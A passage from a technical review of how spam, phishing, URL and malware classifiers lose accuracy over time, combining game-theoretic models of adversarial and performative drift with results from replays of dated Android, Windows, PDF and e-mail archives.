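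To simulate drift without an adversary, the team also trained both filters on Ling-Spam and tested them on a different mail collection. The filters did only slightly worse than when they were trained on that second collection. This suggests that a deliberate change can harm a filter's performance far more than an ordinary one, although a different collection is a poor approximation of the same mail a few years later.

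The game has moves but does not model the time between them, so the ordinary filter's performance collapses in a single step. In a longer version, both sides kept responding to each other, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels. Words that spammers added to look innocent became signs of spam, so spammers dropped them, and the words then looked innocent again. Spammers would never have to drop these words against a fixed filter.

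In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek call the game's assumption that the attacker has perfect knowledge of the classifier unrealistic, and they study attackers who have to reverse engineer it instead. Not knowing the classifier probably delays the collapse more than it prevents it. It may also make the collapse gradual rather than sudden, because some spammers find the weak points sooner than others.

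### Data that depend on the deployed classifier

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, study a similar game in which the person being classified need not be malicious. One player, Jury, publishes a classifier, and the other, Contestant, may then alter their own features. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so Contestant makes a change only if it costs less than 2. For example, if a school admits pupils partly by the number of books at home, parents buy books that nobody reads. Because honest people can also adapt, the resulting errors may not all be missed offenders.

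Jury can plan for this by raising the threshold for acceptance by as much as people can be expected to raise their scores. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient, nearly optimal method for cases where the cost of a change depends only on one value for the starting point and another for the end point. For general costs, even approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP.

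*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) leaves out the costs of responding to a classifier and models only how the responses change the data. For a classifier with parameters θ, D(θ) is the distribution of data that appears once people respond to it. The goal is to minimise the expected loss of θ on D(θ) rather than on the training data. Strategic classification is a special case, and the paper lists fraud detection among the applications because fraudsters adapt to the system in place. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) points out that, in place of a model of people's motives, the theory assumes smooth responses, meaning that a small change in the classifier causes only a small change in the data.

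In this model, deploying the same classifier always leads to the same data. A fixed classifier's accuracy therefore drops once after deployment and then stays level.

The main results of Perdomo and colleagues concern repeated retraining. They simulated a lender scoring 18,357 people from a real credit dataset, where borrowers could alter three of their ten features. Retraining converged within a few rounds when borrowers responded weakly, but never converged when they responded strongly. A classifier reached by convergence is "performatively stable", meaning that retraining on the data that results from its use would return the same classifier. A stable classifier can still have a high error rate, but comparing it with a retrained control would show no decay because both would have the same rate.

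To get a gradual decline, the data must also depend on the past. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let each period's distribution depend on the previous one as well as on the classifier. In one of their examples, a share δ of the population catches up with the current classifier in each period:

d_t = (1 − δ) · d_{t−1} + δ · D(θ)

The FNR of a fixed classifier then moves a share δ of the remaining distance to its final level in each period. If it starts at 5%, its final level is 65% and δ is 0.2 per month, it reaches 17% after one month, 40% after four and 61% after twelve. The rise is steepest at the start. If instead k groups of equal size learn about the classifier, one per period, and each group's response raises the FNR by the same amount, the FNR rises in a straight line for k periods and then stops rising.

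Brown and colleagues prove that, under a fixed classifier, the data distribution converges if each period's distribution depends weakly enough on the one before. Otherwise, the distribution may keep alternating between two states. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the example by adding a component that the classifier does not affect, so the same equation can also include natural drift.

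### The decline in a simple case

Suppose a detector's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with mean 0 for harmless programs and mean μ for malicious ones. The threshold is 2.33, which flags 1% of harmless programs. μ starts at 4, and malware authors lower it by 0.25 each month. The false negative rate (FNR) is Φ(2.33 − μ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

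| Month | Malicious mean | FNR | FPR | Upper limit on FNR from the drift bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| 2 | 3.5 | 12% | 1% | 25% |
| 4 | 3.0 | 25% | 1% | 45% |
| 6 | 2.5 | 43% | 1% | 64% |
| 8 | 2.0 | 63% | 1% | 84% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 80% | 1% | 100% |
| 12 | 1.0 | 91% | 1% | 100% |

The last column uses the total variation distance between the distributions of malicious scores in consecutive months, which is about 0.10. The false negative rate rises by that much only in the seventh month, when the middle of the distribution crosses the threshold.

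Because the scores shift steadily, the FNR follows an S-shaped curve over time. At first, few malicious scores lie near the threshold, so the FNR rises by only 3 points in the first month. It rises by almost 10 points in the seventh month, then more slowly once most malware already gets through. Extrapolating from early results can therefore underestimate later FNRs. A straight line through months 0 and 4 gives an FNR of 66% at month 12, compared with the actual 91%.

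All the additional errors are missed malware, because the scores of harmless software do not change. On LAMDA, the FNR of Haque and colleagues' LightGBM detector similarly rose steeply while its FPR fell. This one-sided pattern fits adversarial drift but doesn't prove it, since ordinary malware updates would also leave the FPR unchanged.

A new threshold would not solve the problem either, because bringing the FNR back to 5% would mean an FPR of 9% at month 4 and 37% at month 8.

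### What can stop the decline

In the example, nothing stops the malicious mean from falling to 0, but costs would. Suppose each author gains 2 from getting a program through and pays 1 for every point by which they lower its score. Only programs that score less than 2 points above the threshold are then worth disguising, so the FNR rises to 63% and stays there. If lowering the score costs twice as much, the FNR stops at 25%. The operator could then keep the FNR at 5% by lowering the threshold one point in advance, as Jury would, but the FPR would rise to 9%. These error rates last only as long as the costs do, and a tool that automates the disguise would start the decline again.

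Some features are hard to change because the attack needs them. A spam message that advertises a website loses its purpose without the link. Hardt and colleagues built this into an experiment on 7,076 reviews, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They simulated spammers who responded to each classifier and who found it hard to remove links, phone numbers and contact details but easy to add words. Their classifier beat a standard one (a linear support vector machine) even when spammers changed little and when the assumed difficulty of each change was partly wrong.

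*Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) describes an experimental way to find the features that a malicious PDF file needs to stay malicious. The researchers delete the file's objects one at a time and run each result in a sandbox, an isolated test system, to see whether it is still malicious. They then replace the objects that seemed necessary with harmless ones and test again, to rule out any that the file doesn't need.

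A detector that relied only on such features would be hard to evade by editing existing files. But a different kind of attack may need other features, so the protection probably lasts only until attackers find one. Harmless files may also contain some of the same features, which limits how much weight a detector can give them.

Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018) argue in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* that a classifier that accepts only a narrow range of inputs delays attacks, but that attackers who get past it learn to imitate harmless inputs closely, which makes their attacks harder to notice and recover from. In the extreme case, malicious and harmless inputs overlap completely, which the paper calls "data nullification", a term from Kantchelian and colleagues. Retraining on the same features is then useless, and the operator needs new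 ones. The example above reaches this point at month 16.

### Why theory gives no rate

The monthly shift of 0.25 is an assumption. At half that speed, the FNR takes 16 months instead of 8 to reach 63%, and at a shift of 1 per month it passes 90% within three months. The true rate depends on how soon attackers notice that they are being blocked, how quickly they share what works, and how much of the incoming malware is new. These numbers can't be taken from the models, because time in the games is measured in moves, not months, and the δ of Brown and colleagues can take any value between 0 and 1.

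The Δ in the drift bound is no easier to obtain. Mazzetto and Upfal consider it unrealistic to assume a known upper limit on drift, and often impossible to estimate the drift itself. Their algorithm works without Δ by comparing recent examples with older ones and extending the training window until the two differ too much. This helps an operator who is about to retrain, but the comparison covers only drift that has already happened.

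The first months of data may not settle the matter either. Suppose an operator sees the FNR rise from 5% to 18% in three months. This fits the S-shaped curve above, which reaches 91% after a year, but it also fits a curve that levels off at 25%, with the FNR closing 30% of the remaining distance each month. In the first two months the curves differ by about 3 points, far too little to detect with 100 malicious apps a month.

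## Malware archives replayed in date order

Theory does not predict how fast accuracy declines, so researchers have to measure it. Malware researchers have some of the longest-running archives of dated samples. Most of their replays use Android apps, because AndroZoo supplies a date for every app and antivirus verdicts for most of them.

For years, though, researchers mostly tested malware detectors on random splits, which ignore the dates. Allix and colleagues (2015) and Miller and colleagues (2016) argued early on that an Android detector's training apps must be older than its test apps, but random splits stayed common. TESSERACT (2019), which Kan and colleagues later extended, cites eight Android detectors whose tests did not match real use, including some of its authors' own work. It then retests two well-known detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. MaMaDroid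 models how an app's functions call one another, and its developers had reported F1 scores of up to 0.99.

| Test | Drebin F1 | MaMaDroid F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random splits, 10% malware | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Date order, 10% malware | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Date order, 90% malware in training and test data | 0.94 | 0.96 |

When the apps were put in date order, Drebin's F1 fell by about a third and MaMaDroid's by more than half. The last row shows how easily a test made up mostly of malware can hide this drop. When 90% of the apps are malicious, a program that flags every app has an F1 of 0.95, so scores of 0.94 and 0.96 don't show skill. MaMaDroid's 0.99 came from a random-split test with 86% malware.

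### Four years of Android apps

The extended study, by Kan and colleagues, covers a longer period and uses 259,230 apps, 26,387 of them malicious. The malicious share was about 10% throughout. They trained Drebin and the neural network DeepDrebin once, on the apps from 2014, and tested them on each of the 48 months from January 2015 to December 2018. In ten-fold cross-validation, which mixes the years, F1 was 0.85 for Drebin and 0.84 for DeepDrebin. In date order, the AUT for F1 over the 48 months was 0.50 for Drebin and 0.49 for DeepDrebin.

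| AUT for F1 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

The yearly figures average out large swings. Drebin's AUT over three-month windows hardly changed during the first nine months (0.75, 0.74 and 0.74). It had fallen to 0.31 by early 2017, then rose to 0.46 that summer and was 0.55 in the summer of 2018, before the drop to 0.14 in the last three months. DeepDrebin's AUT rose and fell in the same periods (0.23, 0.44, 0.52 and 0.13). Neither detector had changed, so the apps in the better months must have been easier to classify, perhaps because older kinds of malware had come back. A model in which malware moves steadily away from the training data, like the S-shaped example above, can't produce such recoveries.

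Over the four years, Drebin missed 13,251 malicious apps and raised 3,201 false alarms. Its recall averaged 0.49 in the first 24 months and 0.39 over all 48, which implies about 0.29 over the last 24. The same calculation gives a fall in precision from 0.85 to about 0.65. Lower recall explains part of that fall, because with fewer correct alarms, false ones make up a larger share of the total. But if the false positive rate had stayed the same, precision would have fallen only to about 0.77. The rate must therefore have risen, from roughly 1% to 1.7%, so Drebin had also become somewhat worse at recognising harmless apps.

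An operator could not have prevented the decline in recall by making the detector flag more apps from the start. Kan and colleagues also trained a version of Drebin on data that was 95% malware, which makes it flag far more apps. Its recall averaged 0.91 in the first two years but only 0.75 over all four, so it must have been near 0.6 in the last two. It also raised 48,891 false alarms, flagging more than a quarter of the harmless apps.

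### What newer labels recovered

When Kan and colleagues retrained both detectors every month on all the apps up to that point, the AUT over 48 months was 0.79 for Drebin and 0.82 for DeepDrebin, close to the cross-validation scores. The later apps were therefore not much harder to classify for a detector that had seen recent examples. The retrained detectors still used the 10,000 features chosen from the 2014 apps, so those features could evidently still separate malware from harmless apps in 2018. The original detectors lost accuracy mainly because the weights they learned in 2014 had gone out of date.

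This control has an unfair advantage because its training data grew every month and it received more than 200,000 correct labels without delay. Updating with fewer labels helps to rule out the amount of data as the main explanation for the gain. The experimenters labelled only the 1% of each month's apps about which the detector was least certain, a total of 1,993 apps in four years, or about 42 a month. That added less than 4% to the original training data, yet it raised the AUT from 0.50 to 0.63 for Drebin and from 0.49 to 0.65 for DeepDrebin, nearly half of the gain from labelling everything.

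| Share of new apps labelled each month | Labels over 48 months | Drebin AUT | DeepDrebin AUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 1% | 1,993 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 5% | 10,052 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 25% | 50,355 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| All | 201,490 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Miller and colleagues estimated that an average company could label about 80 items a day by hand. A quarter of these apps comes to about 35 a day, which is within that capacity, but the collection is a small sample of what an app store receives.

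Kan and colleagues also kept the detectors fixed and had them set aside doubtful apps for a human to check. Drebin set aside 29,391 apps, about 15% of the total, and its AUT rose only to 0.54. DeepDrebin set aside 35,127, and its AUT rose to 0.61. Both improved less than they did with 1,993 new labels, even though a human would have had to check many more apps.

### Why the lead of deep learning did not last

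The longer replay does not support the 2019 paper's suggestion that deep learning might resist time decay better than older methods. The neural network held up best over that paper's two test years, but the test ended while it was still ahead. In the longer replay, the neural network, DeepDrebin, was slightly ahead over the first two years, with an AUT of 0.64 against 0.61, and slightly behind over the last two, with 0.36 against 0.39.

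Kan and colleagues do not explain why the order changed. Both detectors have the same inputs, so the difference must come from how they use those inputs. Drebin adds up one weight per feature, while a neural network can also learn combinations of features. Combinations typical of malware in 2014 may still have been common in 2016 and largely disappeared by 2017, but nobody has tested this. With monthly retraining, the neural network did slightly better over the whole period, so its flexibility seems useful as long as the training examples are recent.

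### LAMDA and the break in 2017

LAMDA, the collection by Haque and colleagues, extends the record to 2025. It has 1,008,381 apps, 37% of them malicious, from every year since 2013 except 2015, for which AndroZoo had no usable entries. The F1 of their LightGBM detector fell from 97% in its training years, 2013 and 2014, to 59% in 2016 and 2017 and 47% from 2018 on (see the table in the previous chapter). Its FNR rose to 64%. The other three classifiers (a neural network, a linear model and a second tree-based model) ended with F1 scores between 42% and 48%.

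These averages combine very different years. The standard deviation of the F1 for 2016 and 2017 is 28 points, although repeated runs on older data hardly differed. With only two years in the group, this works out at an F1 of roughly 87% in 2016 and 32% in 2017. The same calculation gives an FNR of about 20% and 80%. The detector was therefore still fairly useful two years after its training data ended, and nearly useless a year later. Because performance fell so abruptly, a straight line through the three published averages would wrongly suggest a gradual decline.

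Malicious apps fell from 41% of the collection in 2016 to 22% in 2017, but this explains little of the break. If the error rates had stayed at their 2016 level, the smaller share of malware would have lowered F1 by only a few points.

The shortage of malicious apps matters much more in the last two years of the collection. LAMDA has 794 malicious apps from 2024 and 23 from 2025, against more than 44,000 harmless ones in each year. At the average FPR of 1.3%, the harmless apps from 2025 would produce about 580 false alarms, so even a detector that caught all 23 malicious apps would have a precision of 4% and an F1 of 0.07. The average for 2018 to 2025 weights every year equally, so leaving out 2025 would raise it from 47% to about 53%. With only 23 malicious apps, the FNR for 2025 is too imprecise to be of much use.

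The detectors could still partly tell malware from harmless apps. From 2018 on, ROC-AUC averaged 0.78 for LightGBM and 0.84 for the neural network, so a lower threshold would have caught some of the missed malware.

### Three ways of describing an app

Drebin and LAMDA both use static features, which a program reads from an app's files without running the app. Malware authors can often change these without changing what the app does, so features based on behaviour might stay useful for longer. In *McNdroid* (2026), Kamol, Lopez and colleagues tested this on 858,859 AndroZoo apps. They described each app by its static features, by its behaviour in a sandbox (files opened, servers contacted, commands run) and by its call graph, a map of which functions call which others. They trained six kinds of model on apps from 2013 and tested them on apps from later years. Their list of static features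 came only from the training year, unlike LAMDA's. The LightGBM results are typical of the six models.

| F1 by type of feature | 2014 | 2016–2017 | 2018–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Runtime behaviour | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Call graph | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Best combination | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

Runtime behaviour gave worse results than static features at both the start and the end of the period, and it did not stay useful for longer. Sandbox records are often incomplete, because an app may do nothing suspicious until it receives a command or detects a real user. Kamol and colleagues found that leaving these records out at test time slightly improved F1 in several years, while leaving out the static features made F1 collapse in almost every year.

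Combining the features helped in the later period, but less than the table suggests. Kamol and colleagues tried several ways of combining them and report the best one for each model and period, which nobody could have known in advance. For LightGBM in 2018 to 2025, joining static and call-graph features gave an F1 of 0.48, while training one model per feature type and merging their outputs gave 0.32, worse than static features alone. In 2016 and 2017, even the best combination did not help.

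The best combination also did better in 2018 to 2025 than in 2016 and 2017, although the later apps were further from the training data. With static features, ROC-AUC was also higher in the later period for all six models. It rose from 0.82 to 0.84 for LightGBM and from 0.68 to 0.82 for one of the two transformer models. F1 was low in the later period partly because malware was scarce, making up only about 1% of the apps from 2024 and 2025.

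The counts of malware families in *McNdroid* may partly explain the break in 2017 and the later recovery. Between 2016 and 2017, samples of Dowgin, a family common in the training year, fell from 2,259 to 32, and samples of Kuguo, another old family, fell from 4,025 to 3. Dnotua, which had only two samples in the training year, rose from 35 to 3,547. In 2019 some of the old families returned, with 980 samples of Dowgin and 679 of Kuguo. LAMDA comes from the same archive, and its F1 scores also recovered between 2019 and 2022. But some of the returning samples may not have been new. Both collections date an app by when someone submitted it for scanning, so an app written in 2014 and first submitted in 2019 counts as a 2019 app. A detector trained on old malware would easily recognise such apps, so its accuracy would seem to recover.

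### Harmless apps changed more than malware

Kamol and colleagues also measured how far the features of each class had moved from their 2013 distribution. Harmless apps had moved further than malware on all three types of feature, and the call graphs of harmless apps had moved furthest. The causes were probably ordinary changes in software development, such as new programming interfaces, new frameworks and different habits.

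Even so, the FPR in LAMDA fell while the FNR rose steeply, meaning that the detector flagged a smaller share of harmless apps and missed a larger share of malware. The size of a change in the inputs is evidently a poor guide to its effect on accuracy. A harmless app can double in size, adopt a dozen new libraries and still get a low score if it doesn't pick up the features that the detector associates with malware, whereas malware needs to lose only a few of those features to go undetected.

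Regular updates help on this archive too. Kamol and colleagues tested a published method that has experts label up to 400 apps a month and retrains the detector on them. With static features, its F1 was 0.96 in 2014, 0.87 in 2016 and 2017, and 0.71 from 2018 on. With 50 labels a month, it was 0.89, 0.77 and 0.62 over the same periods. The updated detector uses a different kind of model from the fixed ones, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of updating. With 400 labels a month, it ended at about twice the F1 of the fixed LightGBM detector, but its own F1 still fell by 0.25. Either the later malware was harder to detect or 400 labels a month were too few.

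### A collection with a steady share of malware

A fourth Android collection, described in *HIGRAPH* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), avoids most of the problems with class proportions because malware makes up close to 10% of its apps in nearly every year from 2012 to 2022. It represents each of its 499,981 apps as a call graph, with a second graph for each function showing the order in which its instructions can run. The paper's own model had an F1 of 0.76 on a random split. When trained on apps from 2012, it had an AUT of 0.755 up to 2013 and 0.715 up to 2016.

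These figures aren't comparable with Drebin's, although the decline looks much gentler. The 0.76 is a macro F1, the average of one F1 for malware and another for harmless apps. When 90% of the apps are harmless, the F1 for harmless apps is usually high and changes little. An F1 of 0.95 for harmless apps and 0.57 for malware would give the same 0.76. If the AUT figures use the same average, a drop of 4 points would mean a drop of about 8 points for malware alone. Chen and colleagues also count an app as malicious only if at least 15 antivirus products flag it, while the other collections require four, so their data contains mostly widely recognised malware.

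Even this collection has only 1,866 malicious apps from 2021 and 67 from 2022, and the antivirus verdicts for those two years had less time to settle. With 67 apps, a measured FNR of 30% could be off by about 11 percentage points in either direction. The 2022 results therefore can't show whether the decline had continued, stopped or reversed.

### Windows programs

Replays on other kinds of files show a slower decline. Kan and colleagues used EMBER, a public dataset that describes Windows programs by byte statistics, text strings and header fields. They trained a tree-based classifier on programs from the first three months of 2017 and tested it on those from the following 21 months. Its AUT for F1 was 0.80, compared with 0.61 for Drebin over 24 months. F1 fell after January 2018, mainly because recall dropped, and then leveled off.

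That drop is poor evidence of decay over time, because malware that was harder to detect was deliberately included in the 2018 edition of EMBER. At least part of the drop therefore came from the choice of samples. Without the harder samples, the decline on Windows might have been even smaller.

*AsmRAG* (Karbab, 2026), a paper on detecting Windows malware by searching for similar code, gives more recent figures. For comparison, Karbab trained a classifier using EMBER's features and programs first seen before June 2022, then split the test programs by date into four equal groups.

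| Test period | F1 of the EMBER-based classifier |
|---|---|
| June to September 2023 | 0.948 |
| October 2023 to January 2024 | 0.936 |
| February to May 2024 | 0.922 |
| June to December 2024 | 0.905 |

The decline is steady but small, at about 0.3 points a month. A classifier that treats each program as an image fell from 0.932 to 0.898 over the same periods, and Karbab's own system from 0.968 to 0.951. The first test programs appeared a year after the training data ended, so the table leaves out any loss during that first year.

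The collection probably accounts for much of this stability. It contains only 17 malware families, all represented in the training data, so the classifier never had to recognise a new family. Several, such as Neshta and Sality, are viruses that copy themselves into other programs, and their new samples tend to carry a lot of old code. Karbab also left out packed programs, in which a wrapper compresses or encrypts the real code, although Windows malware often uses packing to avoid detection.

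Another of Karbab's experiments suggests that the classifier would have done much worse if the malware had changed more. Karbab compiled the source code of five malware families with different compiler settings, each time leaving one setting out of the training data. F1 was 0.93 when the omitted setting was no optimisation and 0.76 when it was the most aggressive optimisation, although the malicious behaviour was the same in both cases. An ordinary change in how malware authors compile their programs could therefore reduce accuracy by much more than the EMBER-based classifier lost over the whole 2023–2024 test period.

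### PDF files

For malicious PDF files, Kan and colleagues found almost no decline. They used the data behind Hidost, a detector that describes a document by its internal structure. The data include about 1.5 million harmless and 102,234 malicious files from 14 weeks in 2012. A classifier trained on the first four weeks had an AUT of 0.97 over the other ten, with small dips in the third and fifth weeks of testing.

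Kan and colleagues mention the very short test period, ten weeks, as a possible reason for the PDF detector's stable result. Drebin's F1 was also stable for its first nine months, so a ten-week replay would have missed its decline too. The experiment shows that the PDF detector started out much more accurate than Drebin, but not that it would have stayed accurate for longer.

### Why Android may be different

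Kan and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how fast each platform changes. Android frequently gets new versions and programming interfaces, and its apps come from many stores and developers. Windows changes more slowly, and the PDF format hardly changes. Malicious PDF files also often rely on embedded JavaScript, a lasting feature that detectors can use.

There is good evidence that Android apps changed quickly. In the collection by Chen and colleagues, the average call graph grew from 183 functions in 2012 to 1,678 in 2022. But most of these apps were harmless, and changes in harmless apps do not explain why detectors missed more malware. The platform's rapid change can explain the missed malware only if it also changed the malware itself. This is plausible because malware authors use the same tools and interfaces as other developers, but none of these replays measures it.

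The experiments also differ in ways unrelated to the platform. In the EMBER data, a program counts as malicious only if at least 40 antivirus products flag it, compared with four for Android. Malware that 40 products recognise is probably also easier for a new detector to catch. The larger share of malware in EMBER, about 37%, also raises F1, but not by enough to explain the gap. With the recall and FPR of its first two years, Drebin would have had an F1 of about 0.65 at that share, still well below 0.80.

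A fair comparison would test every platform with the same labelling rule, test length and share of malware, and include new families on each. Until someone runs one, the evidence that classifiers decline more slowly on Windows is suggestive, and there is hardly any for PDF files.

### What a replay can and cannot show

In the Android replays, fixed detectors missed far more malware after a few years, and retraining on recent labels would have prevented much of the increase.

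The absolute error rates are less certain, because the archives label a malicious app as harmless if no antivirus product ever recognises it. The most successful evasions are therefore not counted as malware, and the true false negative rate may be higher than the measured one.

Technical filters can remove difficult malware too. Kamol and colleagues started with about 1.5 million apps and excluded more than 40% because at least one of the three kinds of analysis failed. Haque and colleagues dropped apps that their tools could not unpack. Most of these failures were probably accidental, but some malware sabotages such tools. Haque and colleagues cite SoumniBot, an Android trojan that scrambles the file listing its permissions and components so that analysis tools cannot read it properly.

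A replay also leaves out evasion aimed at the detector being tested. If a large app store had relied on Drebin from 2015 on, the detector's accuracy might have started to fall well before the first nine months were over.

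## Archives of spam, phishing, network attacks and fraud

Outside malware research, few researchers have tested a fixed classifier on time-stamped archives, and their results differ widely. A spam filter trained on ten-month-old mail worked almost as well as one trained on new mail, while some network attack detectors eventually rated attacks as more normal than harmless traffic.

Phishing researchers have mostly ignored how phishing changes over time. Fernando and Komninos (2026), in *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift*, review about a dozen phishing detectors, many with reported accuracies of 97% or more, and conclude that the studies behind them do not consider such change. Card fraud is even harder for outsiders to study, because banks rarely release transaction records. The best-known public collection of card payments covers two days in September 2013, which is far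 too short a period to show a classifier losing accuracy over time.

### Malicious web addresses

In an early study, Ma, Saul and colleagues (2009) compared fixed and updated classifiers on live data. *Identifying Suspicious URLs* describes how they collected about 20,000 web addresses a day for 100 days, a third of them malicious. They took the malicious addresses from e-mails that users of a large webmail provider had reported as spam and reviewers had then checked by hand, and the harmless ones from Yahoo's web directory. Their system looked up each address as soon as it arrived and recorded the words in it, who had registered the domain, where the site was hosted and whether it was on a blacklist.

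| Training data | Updates | Wrong verdicts over the whole test |
|---|---|---|
| One day | Never | 3.5% |
| The previous day | Daily | Just under 3% |
| The previous 14 to 17 days | Daily | 1.8% |
| Everything so far, with a different learning method | After every address | About 1% |

The fixed classifier's 3.5% is a cumulative error rate that rose throughout the test, so its error rate in the last days must have been higher than 3.5%. On its worst days it missed 10% to 15% of the malicious addresses.

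Age explains only part of the gap between 3.5% and 1%. The fairest comparison for the fixed classifier is the one retrained on the previous day's addresses, because both had the same amount of training data. The retrained classifier's error was only a little more than half a percentage point lower, and on some days it also missed up to 15% of malicious addresses. Training on two weeks of data instead of one day made a bigger difference. Age still mattered, because when Ma and colleagues trained a classifier once on the first 17 days, its error also rose steadily, although it had about as much data as the classifier that ended at 1.8%.

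The fixed classifiers also used blacklists as an input. These lists contained 55% of the malicious addresses, and their maintainers kept updating them, so this input stayed current even though the classifiers' weights were fixed. Without the blacklists, the decline would probably have been steeper.

The number of features grew from 150,000 on the first day to 2.9 million on the last, because every new word, registrant or network range counted as a new feature. One marketing company registered 27 spam sites under a name that had not appeared before. A classifier with a fixed list of features cannot give weight to such a name. When Ma and colleagues kept updating the weights but allowed no new features, their best learning method did no better than their simplest one, which had an error rate of 2% to 3%.

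In Android detectors, by contrast, features chosen from 2014 apps still worked in 2018 once the weights were updated. Zhang (2024), in *Measuring Concept Drift in Malware and Network Intrusion Detection Models*, likewise found that new features had little effect on malware detection compared with changes in the existing ones. Permissions and system calls probably stay useful longer because they describe what a program does and thousands of programs share them. A registrant's name identifies one culprit and becomes useless when that person picks another.

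### Domain names generated by malware

Some malware uses a formula to produce a long list of domain names. Its operators need to register only one of them to regain contact with the infected machines, so blocking individual names does not stop them. *DRIFT* (Lee, Jung and Jeong, 2026) studies detectors that try to recognise such names from their spelling alone. The malicious names in the study come from DGArchive, whose researchers take malware apart and calculate which names each family generates on which dates. The harmless names come from lists of popular websites.

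They trained ten existing detectors and their own, also called DRIFT, on names from 2017 to 2019, then tested them on names from each year from 2020 to 2025. The table gives five of the results. Endgame and MIT are older neural networks, HMT is a transformer, and the last row is for a Llama 3 language model fine-tuned for the task.

| Detector | FNR 2020 | FNR 2023 | FNR 2025 | FPR 2020 | FPR 2023 | FPR 2025 |
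|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endgame | 5.0% | 6.8% | 7.5% | 3.8% | 4.7% | 12.0% |
| MIT | 7.0% | 8.9% | 10.6% | 2.3% | 2.8% | 7.1% |
| HMT | 6.9% | 8.7% | 10.3% | 2.3% | 2.8% | 7.2% |
| DRIFT | 4.0% | 4.7% | 6.7% | 3.3% | 4.0% | 9.7% |
| Llama 3 | 19.1% | 19.2% | 19.3% | 19.9% | 20.0% | 20.0% |

Every detector except the language model missed more malicious names by the end, a clear but modest increase. The language model's accuracy hardly changed over the six years, but it was wrong about one name in five from the start.

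False alarms increased more than missed names, unlike in the Android archives. Most of that increase came in 2024, when MIT's false positive rate rose to 6.5% from 2.8% the year before, after barely changing for four years. Lee and colleagues attribute the rise to changes in how people name websites, such as new brands and services. But naming habits usually change gradually, and a different mix of websites in the data may account for part of the jump. The collection gained 15.6 million harmless names in 2022, 4.7 million in 2023 and only 1.9 million in 2024, and Alexa, one of its two popularity lists, closed in 2022.

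The malicious names also changed abruptly in 2024. The number of malware families in the collection grew by about four a year, from 58 in 2017 to 81 in 2023, then jumped to 148 in 2024. Either an unusual number of families became active that year or the archive's curators added many at once. The yearly total of names rose by only about 5%, so the new families apparently generated few of them. They therefore have little effect on the overall false negative rate, which is calculated over names rather than families. DRIFT's false negative rate was 14.4% on the 83 families missing from the training data, compared with 5.2% overall.

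In another experiment, Lee and colleagues trained MIT, HMT and a similar detector, NYU, separately on each year's names and tested them on every later year. The false negative rate rose as the gap between training and test years widened. Detectors trained on 2023 data started with low error rates but got worse quickly over the next one or two years, which Lee and colleagues take as evidence that yearly retraining helps only briefly. However, those two years were 2024 and 2025, so the detectors faced the sudden change in the archive immediately, and the result is little guide to how quickly they would have got worse in an ordinary year.

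Lee and colleagues also updated DRIFT and the same three detectors every year, either retraining them from scratch on all the data so far or briefly training the existing models on the latest year's data. Both methods reduced the loss, and the brief update generally worked better, perhaps because it gave recent names more influence.

### E-mail spam

Martins da Cruz and Cormack (2009), in *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters*, reversed the usual replay by keeping the test month fixed and training the same kind of filter on older and older mail, one month's worth at a time. Differences in accuracy therefore can't be due to later test months being harder. They used two people's private mail and measured ranking errors as 1 − ROC-AUC.

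The error here is the share of pairs of one legitimate and one spam message in which the filter ranked the legitimate message above the spam. For one recipient, it rose from about 0.015% with the newest training mail to 0.025% with mail about ten months older. The uncertainty ranged from 0.005% to 0.05%, so the filter may not have become worse. For the other recipient, the error rose at least fivefold after six or seven months, from 0.02% to between 0.1% and 0.2%, but this was still at most two of every thousand pairs.

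They also tried making only the spam or only the legitimate training mail older. At first, when they combined old legitimate mail with new spam, the filter rejected a large share of legitimate messages, even when the legitimate training mail was only a month or two old. It had learned to recognise new messages instead of spam, using server names, software versions and time-zone codes in the message headers, the technical lines that record how a message was sent.

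With these clues removed, training on old spam and new legitimate mail worked nearly as well for the second recipient as training on new mail of both kinds. Old legitimate mail reduced performance more than old spam did, though the difference was less noticeable for the first recipient. If spammers' efforts to avoid filters had been the main cause of ageing, old spam should have reduced performance more.

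The headers may explain why the filter lost accuracy so slowly. A filter that used only the headers performed almost as well as one that used the whole message, while a filter that used only the text did much worse. Martins da Cruz and Cormack suggest that spammers kept rewriting their messages but still sent them through the same kinds of networks of infected computers.

The experiment covers less than a year, which is too short to rule out a later decline. Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues studied a longer period in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (2010). They ran 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010 through six releases, dated 2002 to 2009, of the free spam filter SpamAssassin. SpamAssassin's developers write rules for known tricks, such as misspelling "Viagra", and each rule that matches a message adds to its score.

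The new rules in every release except the newest matched fewer and fewer messages after the release date. The rules from 2002 lasted the longest. The January 2007 release was the best match for more than 65% of the spam from 2006, but for less than 30% of the spam from 2007. Old tricks never disappeared completely, though. In 2010, about 40% of spam still matched an older release better than the newest one.

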